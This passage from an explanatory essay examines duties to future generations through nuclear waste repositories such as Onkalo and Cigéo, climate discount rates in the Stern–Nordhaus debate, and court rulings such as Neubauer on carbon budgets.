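The proposal partly answers the problem of consent. Unborn people still can't agree to anything, but those living near a store in 80 years could demand changes, which people living above a sealed repository couldn't easily do. But the proposal also replaces uncertainty about geology with uncertainty about politics. Shrader-Frechette harshly criticised geologists who claimed to foresee 10,000 years, and a sceptic could ask her how anyone knows that the guards will still be funded in 2090. Most of the people who used the electricity would also die before the final decision.

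The US National Academy of Public Administration, a body that advises government, considered the general problem for the Department of Energy in *Deciding for the Future* (1997). Its panel treated each generation as a trustee for later ones, with a duty not to deprive them of the chance of a life as good as its own. But it held that a generation's main obligation is to the living and the next generation, so concrete near-term hazards take priority over hypothetical long-term ones. It made an exception for actions that pose a realistic threat of irreversible or catastrophic harm, which would need a compelling justification. The panel also described a "rolling present", in which each generation gives the next the skills, resources and opportunity to deal with any problems it passes on.

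This makes the task more manageable, because nobody has to guess what people will eat in the year 300,000. The stewards also don't have to last as long as the plutonium, only until someone finds a better treatment or decides to bury the waste. The calculation about a hundred centuries of guarding is therefore less damaging than it looks. But a duty owed mainly to the next generation or two gives very little protection to a person in the year 12,000, whose safety would depend on every generation in between doing its part.

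Experience at the Asse II salt mine in Germany supports the stewards' case. Between 1967 and 1978, the operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste in the mine, with no serious plan to retrieve them. Water has been seeping in since the 1980s, and the German government now intends to retrieve the drums, at a cost of billions of euros. The experts who had trusted the salt to contain the waste were wrong within a lifetime, and people could respond only because the mine was still open.

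The choice depends a great deal on how each option fails. A sealed repository could leak for centuries before anyone noticed, and repairing it would require mining. A surface store is easy to inspect and repair, but if the guards leave, the casks will eventually corrode, with no rock or clay to contain the leak. Someone who expects institutions to collapse should therefore prefer sealing, but there is a good reason to wait if one expects them to last and learn.

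### Control that is unnecessary but not impossible

In the late 1980s, Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste, then known as KASAM, suggested as a compromise that a repository should make monitoring and repairs unnecessary but not impossible. Later generations would have no duty to look after the waste, but they could still take charge of it if they knew more than we do or wanted something different.

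The formula is attractive because it requires no sacrifice of safety, but somebody has to decide how much difficulty counts as "impossible". Swedish engineers have shown that retrieval is feasible, at least at an early stage. In an underground laboratory, they freed a full-size test canister from swollen clay by washing the clay away with salty water. Doing this for thousands of canisters, after the tunnels and shafts had been filled, would be a large mining project that a rich society could manage but a poor one that had just discovered a leak might not.

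France has tried to write the compromise into law. A 2006 act required any deep repository to be reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 act defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations to continue building and operating the repository or to reassess earlier choices and change course. Andra, the national waste agency, would build the repository, Cigéo, in stages in a clay layer about 500 metres under eastern France. The repository would begin with a pilot phase, and Parliament would have to pass another law before full operation. Andra must consult the public and review the project at least every five years. It must also be able to retrieve waste packages while the repository operates, and only a further law can authorise final closure.

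This gives about four generations a real say and leaves everyone after them with a sealed site. The division seems sensible because the people who work in the repository will learn most about how it behaves. But keeping tunnels open has dangers, including fire, flooding and a government abandoning the site half full.

France's own experience with chemical waste gives another reason for caution, because retrieval became impractical while it was still legally allowed. In the 1990s the authorities let a company called StocaMine put toxic waste in an old potash mine in Alsace, on the promise that it could be taken out again. A fire ended operations in 2002. Workers later removed some of the most hazardous material, mostly waste containing mercury, but the tunnels were closing in, and the government decided to seal in the remaining tens of thousands of tonnes.

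### Making the users pay in advance

If the people who use nuclear power are to bear the burden of disposal, they have to pay while they use it. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required American power companies to pay the government a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, starting in 1983. The companies passed the cost on to their customers, so a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year paid about $10.

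In return for the fee, the Department of Energy was supposed to start collecting the spent fuel in 1998, but it never did. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the department, having given up on Yucca Mountain, couldn't keep charging the fee without properly assessing what disposal would cost, and the fee dropped to zero in May 2014. The fund still holds more than $40 billion on paper, but Congress has to vote before anyone can spend it. Taxpayers have paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages because the companies still have to store the fuel. The users paid for a repository that hasn't been built, and Americans born after 1998 are helping to cover the cost of the delay.

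Finland tied the money more closely to the work. According to its economy ministry, TEM (2026), users of nuclear energy must manage the waste and bear its full cost, and companies have paid into a State Nuclear Waste Management Fund since 1988. The fund's target is the estimated cost of managing existing waste, so there would be enough money even if the reactors shut down tomorrow. As the companies complete parts of the work, the target falls and they can recover some of what they paid.

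Such a fund will fall short if the cost estimate behind it is too low. Posiva, which will run the Finnish repository, has not published the cost of building it, but ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) put it at around €1 billion. Running the repository for a century will cost more, and any estimate of wages and prices in 2110 is uncertain. Posiva's owners, the power companies Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) and Fortum, remain responsible for its finances, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), so they bear the risk of a shortfall as long as they exist. Germany's utilities got better terms in 2017, when they paid about €24 billion into a public fund and left the state to cover any later overrun.

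Advance payment covers the work of disposal, but it doesn't compensate anyone for a leak thousands of years later.

### Warning people 10,000 years ahead

Even sealed waste needs some protection from people who don't know it is there. WIPP, the repository for weapons waste in New Mexico, lies in a salt bed in a region with oil, gas and potash. One of the most likely ways for the waste to escape is through a crew drilling into the repository long after everyone has forgotten it. The EPA's 1985 standard therefore requires the most permanent markers and records practicable.

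In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of experts to design markers that would survive for 10,000 years and still make sense. The teams included anthropologists, linguists, materials scientists, astronomers and an artist. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and few English speakers can read English from a thousand years ago. The teams therefore suggested messages at several levels, from a simple warning that people had made something dangerous here to an explanation of what was buried, when and why. They added drawings of frightened or sick faces in case nobody could read the words. Some members also proposed shaping the land to look threatening, with giant stone thorns or jagged earthworks.

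Markers can be built to survive, but getting people to obey them is much harder. Thieves have broken into royal tombs for thousands of years, and a field of huge stone thorns in the desert could easily draw tourists, treasure hunters and archaeologists. Later people may also carry off any valuable material used in a marker. The Department of Energy eventually planned a plainer design, with a large earth bank around the site, granite pillars, small buried markers and rooms of information. The inscriptions would be in Navajo and the six official languages of the United Nations, and archives elsewhere would hold copies of the records.

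The linguist Thomas Sebeok had suggested in 1984 that people should renew the message every few generations, with an "atomic priesthood" to keep the knowledge alive through ritual and legend. This applies rolling stewardship to information instead of waste, and it has the same weakness. When the EPA certified WIPP in 1998, it refused to let the department assume that markers and records would reduce the chance of drilling, so the safety calculation doesn't depend on anyone understanding the warnings. The warnings could still help later people exercise a choice, because nobody can decide to monitor or remove waste without knowing it exists.

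### Finland's Onkalo repository

Finland has come closer than any other country to sealing up spent fuel for good, at Onkalo, on the western island of Olkiluoto. The tunnels are about 430 metres deep. Posiva will place the fuel in cast-iron inserts inside copper shells five centimetres thick, lower the canisters into holes in the tunnel floor and pack clay around them. The clay swells when wet, which should slow water and hold each canister in place. The American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a machine took about ten hours to bore the first hole for real waste, 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres across, in rock 1.9 billion years old.

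Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, took much longer to review Posiva's application for an operating licence than the government had first asked. Posiva applied at the end of 2021, and the ministry originally wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023. In December 2025, STUK explained in *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* (roughly, "disposal can begin when it is known to be safe") that the most important remaining doubts concerned long-term safety. Posiva had switched to a different clay from the one in its original plans and still had to show how the new clay would perform over tens of thousands of years.

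STUK gave its favourable statement on 4 August 2026. Its reviewers had looked at least 100,000 years ahead, and as far as a million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). They concluded that Posiva had met the safety requirements for a licence, but TEM reported that they asked for conditions, including an earlier periodic safety assessment, an update of the long-term safety case, and additions to some disposal plans. The regulator evidently thought the evidence was good enough to proceed, but not complete.

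The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) called it the world's first for the final disposal of spent fuel. The licence runs to the end of 2070 and covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reported that Posiva can't start until it finishes its commissioning tests and STUK inspects the facility and confirms that it meets every condition for safe operation. Posiva has given no start date. It must submit a new safety assessment and an updated case for long-term safety within ten years of the licence.

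Critics focus on the copper canisters. Heinz Smital of Greenpeace told dpa-AFX that radioactive material could pollute the groundwater if the canisters failed, and that most countries rely on the surrounding rock instead. He overstates the contrast, since Posiva also chose the site for its stable and nearly watertight rock. But crystalline bedrock has cracks that can carry water, so containment does depend more on the canister and the clay than it would in a thick layer of salt or clay.

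Researchers at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology have gone further and claimed that copper can corrode even in pure water without oxygen, which the designers had thought practically impossible. Other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the effect at a rate that would matter. There is less dispute that sulphide, which some underground bacteria produce, attacks copper. Safety therefore depends partly on how well the clay keeps sulphide away. Sweden plans to use the same kind of canister. In 2018 an environmental court there advised the government that questions about corrosion were still open, but the Swedish radiation regulator was satisfied, and the government approved the project in 2022. If the critics are right, some canisters could fail much earlier than planned, though probably still after everyone involved in the decision has died.

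The Finnish plan also leaves much work to people not yet born. Posiva expects to place canisters until the 2120s, and only then to fill and close the repository and hand responsibility and the essential records to the state. Its chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, told World Nuclear News that a stable society had been a precondition for the licence. The plan depends on Finland remaining stable for another hundred years, until the repository is closed.

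Finns can still change their minds during that century. When the government allowed construction in 2015, it required Posiva to analyse, in its application for an operating licence, how people could retrieve the waste, according to the announcement reposted by Kearney (2015), *Posiva receives a construction licence for a spent nuclear fuel disposal facility*. The present licence will expire about half a century before the planned closure, so a later government will have to decide whether to let Posiva place the remaining canisters.

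## How much has climate economics counted losses to later generations?

Nuclear waste regulators limit the harm that may reach later people, whereas economists who advise governments on climate change have usually priced it. They estimate what later people would lose if emissions continued, compare this with the cost of cutting emissions now, and recommend cutting until a further cut would cost more than it saved. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, points out that this is already a moral exercise, because it weighs the goodness of benefits against the badness of costs. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so the recommended cut depends heavily on how much a loss in 2126 counts in a decision made in 2026.

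### What a discount rate does

Discounting converts a future sum into its equivalent today. *Debating Climate Economics* explains it with a loan. If the interest rate is 3%, borrowing £100 now means repaying £103 in a year, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. The reductions compound, so a loss of L pounds after t years, at a yearly discount rate r, has a present value of L ÷ (1 + r)^t.

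A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth $249,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, but only $4,700 at 5.5%. A government that uses the lower rate should therefore be willing to spend 53 times as much today to prevent the same loss. Both rates come from prominent economists writing within about a year of each other.

### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much of its income a nation should save. The formula that economists now name after him gives the lowest return, r, at which it is worth a society giving up one dollar of consumption this year to get 1 + r dollars next year.

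If people will be richer next year, an extra dollar will do them less good then than it would now. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth 1 ÷ c^η to someone who consumes c dollars a year, where η (eta) measures aversion to inequality. A dollar then does half as much good to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. If consumption grows at a rate g per year, next year's dollar is worth less than this year's by a factor of (1 + g)^η.

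The society may also care less about next year's welfare just because it comes later. This is pure time preference, δ (delta), and it reduces the value of next year's dollar by a further factor of 1 + δ. The trade breaks even when the extra dollars exactly make up for both reductions:

1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η

For small percentages this is very nearly

r = δ + ηg

or, in words, the discount rate equals pure time preference plus aversion to inequality times the growth of consumption. The two terms give quite different reasons for counting a later loss at less than its full amount, and someone can accept one and reject the other.

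### Stern against Nordhaus

The British government published the Stern Review, by the economist Nicholas Stern, in October 2006. It called for deep cuts in emissions, starting almost immediately. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built a widely used model of the climate and the economy called DICE, thought that cuts should start modestly and become steeper later. Under gradual plans like his, greenhouse gases would pass the equivalent of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide within a century. The world would have warmed by about 2.5°C by then and would continue to warm.

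| | Pure time preference (δ) | Aversion to inequality (η) | Growth (g) | Discount rate | $1 million lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | $4,700 |

(Growth slows over time in Nordhaus's model, and the discount rate falls with it, so a constant 5.5% overstates his discounting of the far future. At 4% the loss would be worth about $19,800.)

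The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta compared the two men's work within days of the Review's release. The climate science in their models differed somewhat, but Dasgupta (2006) found that their real disagreement was about ethics. Nordhaus had until recently used a pure time preference that began at 3% a year and fell to about 1% over 300 years, with η equal to 1. At 2% growth, those values give a starting discount rate of 5%, close to the 5.5% from his newer ones. He had halved his pure time preference and doubled his aversion to inequality, but the discount rate barely changed because he chose the parameters to fit the returns that investors actually earn.

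The two rates in the table differ by 4.1 percentage points. Of these, 2.7 come from the assumption that later people will be richer and so need the money less. The other 1.4 come from pure time preference, which treats later people as mattering less, though people often describe the dispute as being about that.

### Why nobody discounts nuclear waste this way

Discounted at 1.4% a year, a loss of $1 million in 10,000 years has a present value of less than a dollar divided by 10⁵⁴. A loss of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, has a present value of one dollar if it happens in about 2,300 years, or in about 600 years at a rate of 5.5%. At either rate, a repository that would poison everyone in the year 12,000 would pass a cost-benefit test if it saved one cent today.

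In 1985 the EPA set a ceiling of 1,000 deaths over 10,000 years, counting a death in the ninety-ninth century as much as one in the first. If it had discounted deaths at 1.4% a year, 1,000 deaths spread evenly over the period would have counted as about seven.

An economist who favours a 1.4% discount rate for the next century could consistently refuse to use it for nuclear waste. Most of that rate comes from assuming that consumption grows by 1.3% a year, which can't continue for 10,000 years. Consumption would by then be more than 10^48 times its present level.

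### Will later people be rich enough to bear the loss?

The argument from growth is reasonable over a single century. If consumption per person grows 1.3% a year, people in 2126 will consume 3.6 times as much as people do now, and at 2% they will consume more than seven times as much. Asking a poor generation to sacrifice for a rich one needs some justification, and people in 1926 would have had good reason to object to going hungry so that we could have more.

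Even if people in 2126 are richer on average, those whom climate change hurts most are likely to be poor farmers and residents of low-lying coasts, and some of them may be poorer than a typical European is today. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Applying this weighting consistently would also require very large transfers from rich people to poor people now, which few governments that discount for growth have attempted.

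Growth also depends on the climate. Stern (2014) argued in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* that many discussions of discounting went wrong partly by neglecting how large the damage might be. If warming made consumption shrink by 1% a year, Stern's own parameters would give a discount rate of 0.1 − 1, or −0.9%, and a later loss would count for more than the same loss today. An economist who chooses a discount rate by assuming steady growth, then uses that rate to show that warming isn't very costly, has assumed part of the conclusion.

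Harms that money can't repair raise a further problem. Losing some income matters little to a rich person, but wealth can't bring back an extinct species or a drowned island. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An even sterner review*, added this to Nordhaus's DICE model. They argued that as people acquire more manufactured goods while nature stays the same or declines, natural goods become relatively scarce and their price should rise. If the value of a wetland rises by 3% a year relative to other goods and the discount rate is 5.5%, a loss in 100 years worth $1 million at today's prices has a present value of about $91,000. It would be $4,700 if the wetland's relative value stayed constant. Rising prices can therefore offset much of the effect of a high discount rate, although nobody knows how well manufactured goods will replace natural ones.

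Discounting also applies to deaths. Richer people will pay more to avoid a risk of dying, so the money value that economists place on preventing a death rises with income. If it rises in proportion to income, it cancels all the growth discounting in Stern's calculation, and a death in 100 years counts for about 90% of a death today. With Nordhaus's parameters it still counts for only about a thirtieth, because his η of 2 discounts at twice the rate of growth and he adds 1.5% a year for time alone.

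### Does a later date matter in itself?

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". If John dies in 2030 and Mary dies in 2130, both at 40 and of the same illness, it is hard to see why an impartial judge should consider Mary's death less bad. Yet at Nordhaus's discount rate of 1.5% a year, her death counts for less than a quarter as much as his. At that rate, one death today would count as much as about 1,700 deaths 500 years from now.

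Broome has defended Ramsey's impartial view in his work on climate since the early 1990s. He also objects to taking the discount rate from markets, because prices reflect only the preferences of people who buy and sell. Later generations, who will bear much of the damage, can't take part in today's markets.

Nordhaus replied that the Review's results came from "an extreme assumption about discounting" (quoted in *Debating Climate Economics*) and that the discount rate should match the return on real investments. His best argument is that the money could do more good if invested. For example, suppose spending $249,000 today would prevent a $1 million loss in 100 years. The same money invested at 5.5% would grow to almost $53 million by then. Later people would prefer the investment, so an economist can recommend it entirely for their sake.

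The argument works only if somebody makes the investment and leaves it alone for a century. If the present generation skips the emissions cuts and spends the savings on itself, later people get neither the stable climate nor the $53 million. The American nuclear waste fund has collected tens of billions of dollars without producing a repository, which suggests that money set aside for later people doesn't reliably reach them. There is also no single market rate. Shares have historically earned far more than safe government bonds, and Stern's lower rate is closer to the return on bonds.

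Dasgupta agreed with Stern that pure time preference should be very low but thought Stern's η of 1 was too small. In a simple economy where capital earns 4% and neither technology nor population grows, people would have to save 97.5% of their output under Stern's values. Raising η to 3 reduces this to about a third. Someone can therefore agree with Ramsey that dates don't matter and still discount heavily. With δ at 0.1% and growth at 2%, an η of 2.7 gives Nordhaus's discount rate of 5.5%.

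Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, rejected the demand for impartiality. They complained that the Review had ignored agent-relative ethics, which holds that people may rightly give more weight to those closer to them. They traced this view to David Hume and thought that most of the world's public probably sees later generations this way. Parents do put their own children first, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong.

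Partiality towards one's family supports some preference for nearer generations, but not discounting by a constant percentage each year. Someone may care more about her daughter than about her great-grandson, yet have no reason to favour the thirtieth generation over the thirty-first. People are also normally allowed to favour their family when giving benefits, but not by harming others. A father may pay for his own son's schooling and not the neighbour's, but he may not burn his rubbish where the smoke makes the neighbour's son ill, and emitting greenhouse gases is more like burning the rubbish.

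### Stern's allowance for extinction

Stern agreed with Ramsey that people's welfare should not count for less just because they live later. He still set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could kill everyone and there is no point in saving for people who will never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of being wiped out each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Stern's rate therefore implies an almost 10% chance of extinction per century.

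Some critics thought this far too high for the hazards Stern had in mind, and he didn't derive it from asteroid counts or studies of nuclear war. Still, the allowance is the most defensible form of pure time preference, since it discounts later welfare only for the chance that it won't occur. It can't justify Nordhaus's 1.5%, though, because a 1.5% yearly chance of extinction would give humanity a 78% chance of dying out within a century.

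The Stern Review discounts later losses for the chance that humanity will go extinct before they occur, which it puts at 0.1% a year. This works for a sea wall, because building one doesn't change that chance, but it fails for decisions that affect the risk of extinction. Suppose a policy would double the yearly risk to 0.2%. The discount rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, so the more dangerous the policy, the less its harm to later people would count. If the yearly risk then stayed constant, the policy would cut humanity's expected survival from about 1,000 years to about 500. That loss is the main thing at stake, but it appears in the formula only as a small increase in the discount rate.

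An analyst can fix this by taking the extra danger out of the discount rate and listing extinction as one of the outcomes, with its own probability and its own value. But then somebody has to say how bad extinction would be. The Ramsey rule can't answer that, because it compares slightly more with slightly less consumption for people who exist in either case. (Economists who model when to build advanced AI face the same difficulty.)

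### Weitzman's small chance of catastrophe

Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought Stern's discount rate was too low but his advice might still be right. The calculations on both sides relied mainly on the most likely amounts of warming and damage. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that the unlikely extremes could matter more than everything else combined.

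Weitzman's argument starts from how little anyone can learn about extreme warming. Scientists have never observed a modern civilisation at, say, 10°C of warming, and a limited record can't rule out extreme outcomes. In his model, this uncertainty gives the probability distribution a "fat tail", meaning that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. The value of an extra dollar, however, rises very fast as people become destitute.

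Suppose, for illustration, that η is 2 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level. A dollar would then be worth 100 times as much, so this possibility adds 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1, to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall to a hundredth, where a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much, adds 1. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a fall to a thousandth adds 10. Each outcome is less likely than the one before but adds more, so if the pattern continues, the total grows without limit and no ordinary discount rate can make it finite. If the probabilities instead fell a thousandfold at each step, the three contributions would be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the analyst could ignore the extremes.

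Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result depends on both a fat tail and the assumption that a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed the second assumption would give up almost everything it had to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin, whether from asteroids or climate change, and no society behaves like that. He also thought that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to change policy once the warning signs appeared.

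The reply removes the infinity, which Weitzman himself didn't take literally. He accepted that an analyst could put an upper limit on the loss, but pointed out that the answer would then depend on the limit chosen. In the example, stopping the list at a hundredfold fall gives a total of 1.1, and stopping at a thousandfold fall gives 11.1. No market price or experiment can show where to stop. Nordhaus's point about changing course is stronger, at least for disasters that develop over decades, but it helps less if the climate system has already passed a point of no return by the time anyone sees the signs.

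### What governments now charge for a tonne of carbon

Governments use these ideas mostly through the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Analysts estimate how much the tonne adds to warming and how much harm follows each year, then discount the harm and add it up. If the figure is $100, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions has a climate benefit of $100 million, which regulators can compare with the rule's cost to industry.

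According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), US agencies have used estimates of this cost since 2008. Lisa Friedman reported in the *New York Times* in 2025 that the figure per tonne was $42 under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. The first Trump administration got its low figure largely by leaving out harm to other countries and adding a higher discount rate to the calculation. Changing the discount rate alone moved the EPA's 2023 estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 from $120 at 2.5% to $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%.

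In November 2023 the White House also changed Circular A-4, its general instructions for analysing regulations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* (2023) records that the new version lowered the discount rate to 2% and explained when agencies could count effects abroad. The 2003 version had used 3% and 7%. The present value of our $1 million loss in 100 years is $138,000 at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%.

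For distant effects, the 2023 circular let the discount rate fall further, to 1.1% by the 2160s, because the right rate is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a $1 million loss in 100 years is worth either $370,000 or $1,150 today, and the average is about $185,000. A constant rate of 1.7% gives the same value, well below the 4% midpoint of the two rates. Over 200 years, the equivalent constant rate is 1.35%. It falls with time because the value calculated at 7% becomes negligible, so the average depends almost entirely on the value calculated at 1%.

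This regime lasted 14 months. The White House rescinded the new circular in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, by one of its peer reviewers), and an executive order brought back the 2003 version with its 3% and 7% discount rates (EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). A separate order disbanded the group of officials who set the social cost of carbon. In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies that there was no longer a uniform federal estimate of that cost. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) wrote that occasions for putting a money value on emissions would be "few to none" and that agencies should normally consider only domestic effects.

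Clark's reason was that the uncertainties were too great. He listed eight, including future growth and the right discount rate. Most of them are real, as the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus shows, though he also listed doubt about whether emissions are changing the climate at all, which very few climate scientists share. But when an analysis adds up costs and benefits in dollars, leaving out the damage has the same result as setting it at zero, and hardly any economist who has studied climate change thinks zero is the best estimate. A month later the EPA proposed to repeal carbon limits on power plants, and Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the agency's analysis put no price on the resulting climate damage.

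The administration went further on 12 February 2026, when it revoked the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that six greenhouse gases threaten human health. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* that the finding had triggered the legal duty to regulate those gases, and they expected several court challenges to the repeal. Trump said the repeal, which also ended emissions standards for vehicles, would save $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) found that the government's own analyses put the costs at between hundreds of billions of dollars and more than $1.4 trillion. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the savings figure covers only the years up to 2055, so it leaves out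 any effects on people born after that.

Some states still put a price on the damage. WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026) reported in October that the new energy plan of Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, puts it at $262 a tonne of carbon emissions. Steve Haner of the Jefferson Forum called the number "made-up stuff" for selling wind and solar power. Tim Cywinsky of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was open to debating the number but said that planning without one meant "flying blind". Researchers are also still finding damage to add to the estimates. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Climate Change* that valued the output lost when workers are too hot at $41 for each ton emitted in 2025, more than a fifth of the Biden administration's total figure.

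Germany's environment agency has been unusually open about the ethical choice. In 2020 it published two values for a tonne of carbon dioxide, €195 with a pure time preference of 1% and €680 with none, so that officials could see how counting later people equally would change the result. In 2009 Britain stopped basing its figure on the damage from warming. Its officials instead estimate the cost of meeting the country's emissions targets and use that as the price of carbon when judging other policies. The discount rate therefore no longer determines how much later people are protected from warming, because Parliament has already decided that by setting the targets.

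## What have climate treaties and courts said is owed to later generations?

In 1992 governments promised to protect the climate for later generations. But a climate target protects them only while governments keep to it, and people who are not yet born can't complain if governments don't. Lawyers have since tried to get courts to enforce the promise, with mixed results.

### The promise of 1992

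Nearly every state has joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its first principle, Article 3(1) in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, says that the parties "should protect the climate system for the benefit of present and future generations". They should do so on the basis of equity and according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that every state has duties but rich countries should take the lead.

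Article 3 gave later generations no enforceable claim, partly because of its wording. It uses "should" where a firm duty would use "shall", and its opening words only require the parties to "be guided" by its principles when they carry out the rest of the treaty. The American lawyer Daniel Bodansky recorded in his 1993 commentary on the convention that the United States had pressed for those opening words because it didn't want the principles to become legal duties in their own right. The article also sets no temperature, quantity of emissions or date against which a judge could measure a state's conduct. Only states are parties, and one can take another to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) under the convention only if both have accepted this in advance, which very few have.

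In the Paris Agreement of 2015, the parties agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, although each state still decides how much to cut its emissions. In 2021, German judges assessed a statute against that temperature goal.

### The German carbon budget case

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required emissions to fall by at least 55% between 1990 and 2030, on the way to climate neutrality by 2050. It set yearly emission limits up to 2030 and left the government to set later ones in 2025. The Act's challengers included the activist Luisa Neubauer, German children, people living near the German coast, residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), is usually known as *Neubauer*.

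The court started from the fact that carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that warming depends roughly on the total amount people have emitted. Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed budget. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, had estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes from 2018 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 billion for 2°C. Germany's official environmental advisers used a limit of 1.75°C and allotted the country 1.1% of the global budget, equal to its share of the world's population, which left 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards.

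The Act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, of which a little over 6 billion would be carbon dioxide. Those carbon dioxide emissions would use more than nine-tenths of the budget in eleven years, leaving less than 1 billion tonnes, barely enough for another year at the level of emissions expected in 2031. The Act's figures did not include international flights and shipping.

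Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with a responsibility towards future generations. The judges read this as a duty to reach climate neutrality, and held that the duty gains weight against other interests as warming gets worse. A parliament in the 2030s with almost no carbon budget left would therefore have to restrict driving, heating, manufacturing and much else, even if people still lacked clean alternatives. So the generous emissions allowance up to 2030 already limited people's later freedom.

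Germany's Federal Constitutional Court summarized its ruling in *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). It said that one generation may not use up large portions of the carbon budget while making a relatively small part of the effort to cut emissions, if this would leave the next with a drastic burden and "comprehensive losses of freedom".

The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, since it left the 2030 target in force and only gave parliament until the end of 2022 to make proper rules for the years after 2030. The judges would not treat 6.7 billion tonnes as a hard limit, because the IPCC's uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions was 400 billion tonnes in either direction, almost as much as the whole 1.5°C budget. But they noted that the true budget could be smaller as well as larger, so parliament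 had to prepare for the worse case. The court used uncertainty better than the EPA did at Yucca Mountain, where uncertainty helped to justify a looser limit.

The complainants also lost their most obvious claim, that the state was failing to protect their lives and health from climate change. The court thought that Germany might still protect its residents adequately, even at around 2°C of warming, with measures such as flood defences and cooler cities. The young complainants won protection from sudden and severe climate laws later in their lives, rather than from climate change itself. The Ecologic Institute (2021) likewise stressed that the decision concerned only fundamental rights and did not assess German climate policy in general.

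### Who may sue for the unborn?

The people who sued in *Neubauer* relied on their own rights, not those of future generations. The court accepted this because they would probably still be alive when the restrictions came. It said that unborn people "do not yet carry any fundamental rights". The state has a duty to protect them, but the court called this duty purely objective, meaning that no individual has a right to enforce it. The two associations couldn't enforce it either. Parliament had considered adding an individual right to environmental protection when it reformed the constitution in 1994, but decided against it. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal couldn't challenge future restrictions in Germany, which would never apply to them. They could complain about harm from warming, but they lost.

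This kind of claim can cover harms up to about one lifetime ahead. It succeeded because the budget would run out around 2031, when a teenager of 2021 would be in her twenties. Her grandchildren may benefit too, but only because their interests happen to match hers. If a policy postponed all the harm until everyone now alive had died, as a well-built waste repository might, no living person could bring the same complaint.

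Some courts have gone further. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn, but the ruling itself didn't cancel any. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women but rejected the claims of individual members. It let associations sue partly because later generations have no voice in today's politics. The German judges had made the same point but didn't think it gave associations a right to sue.

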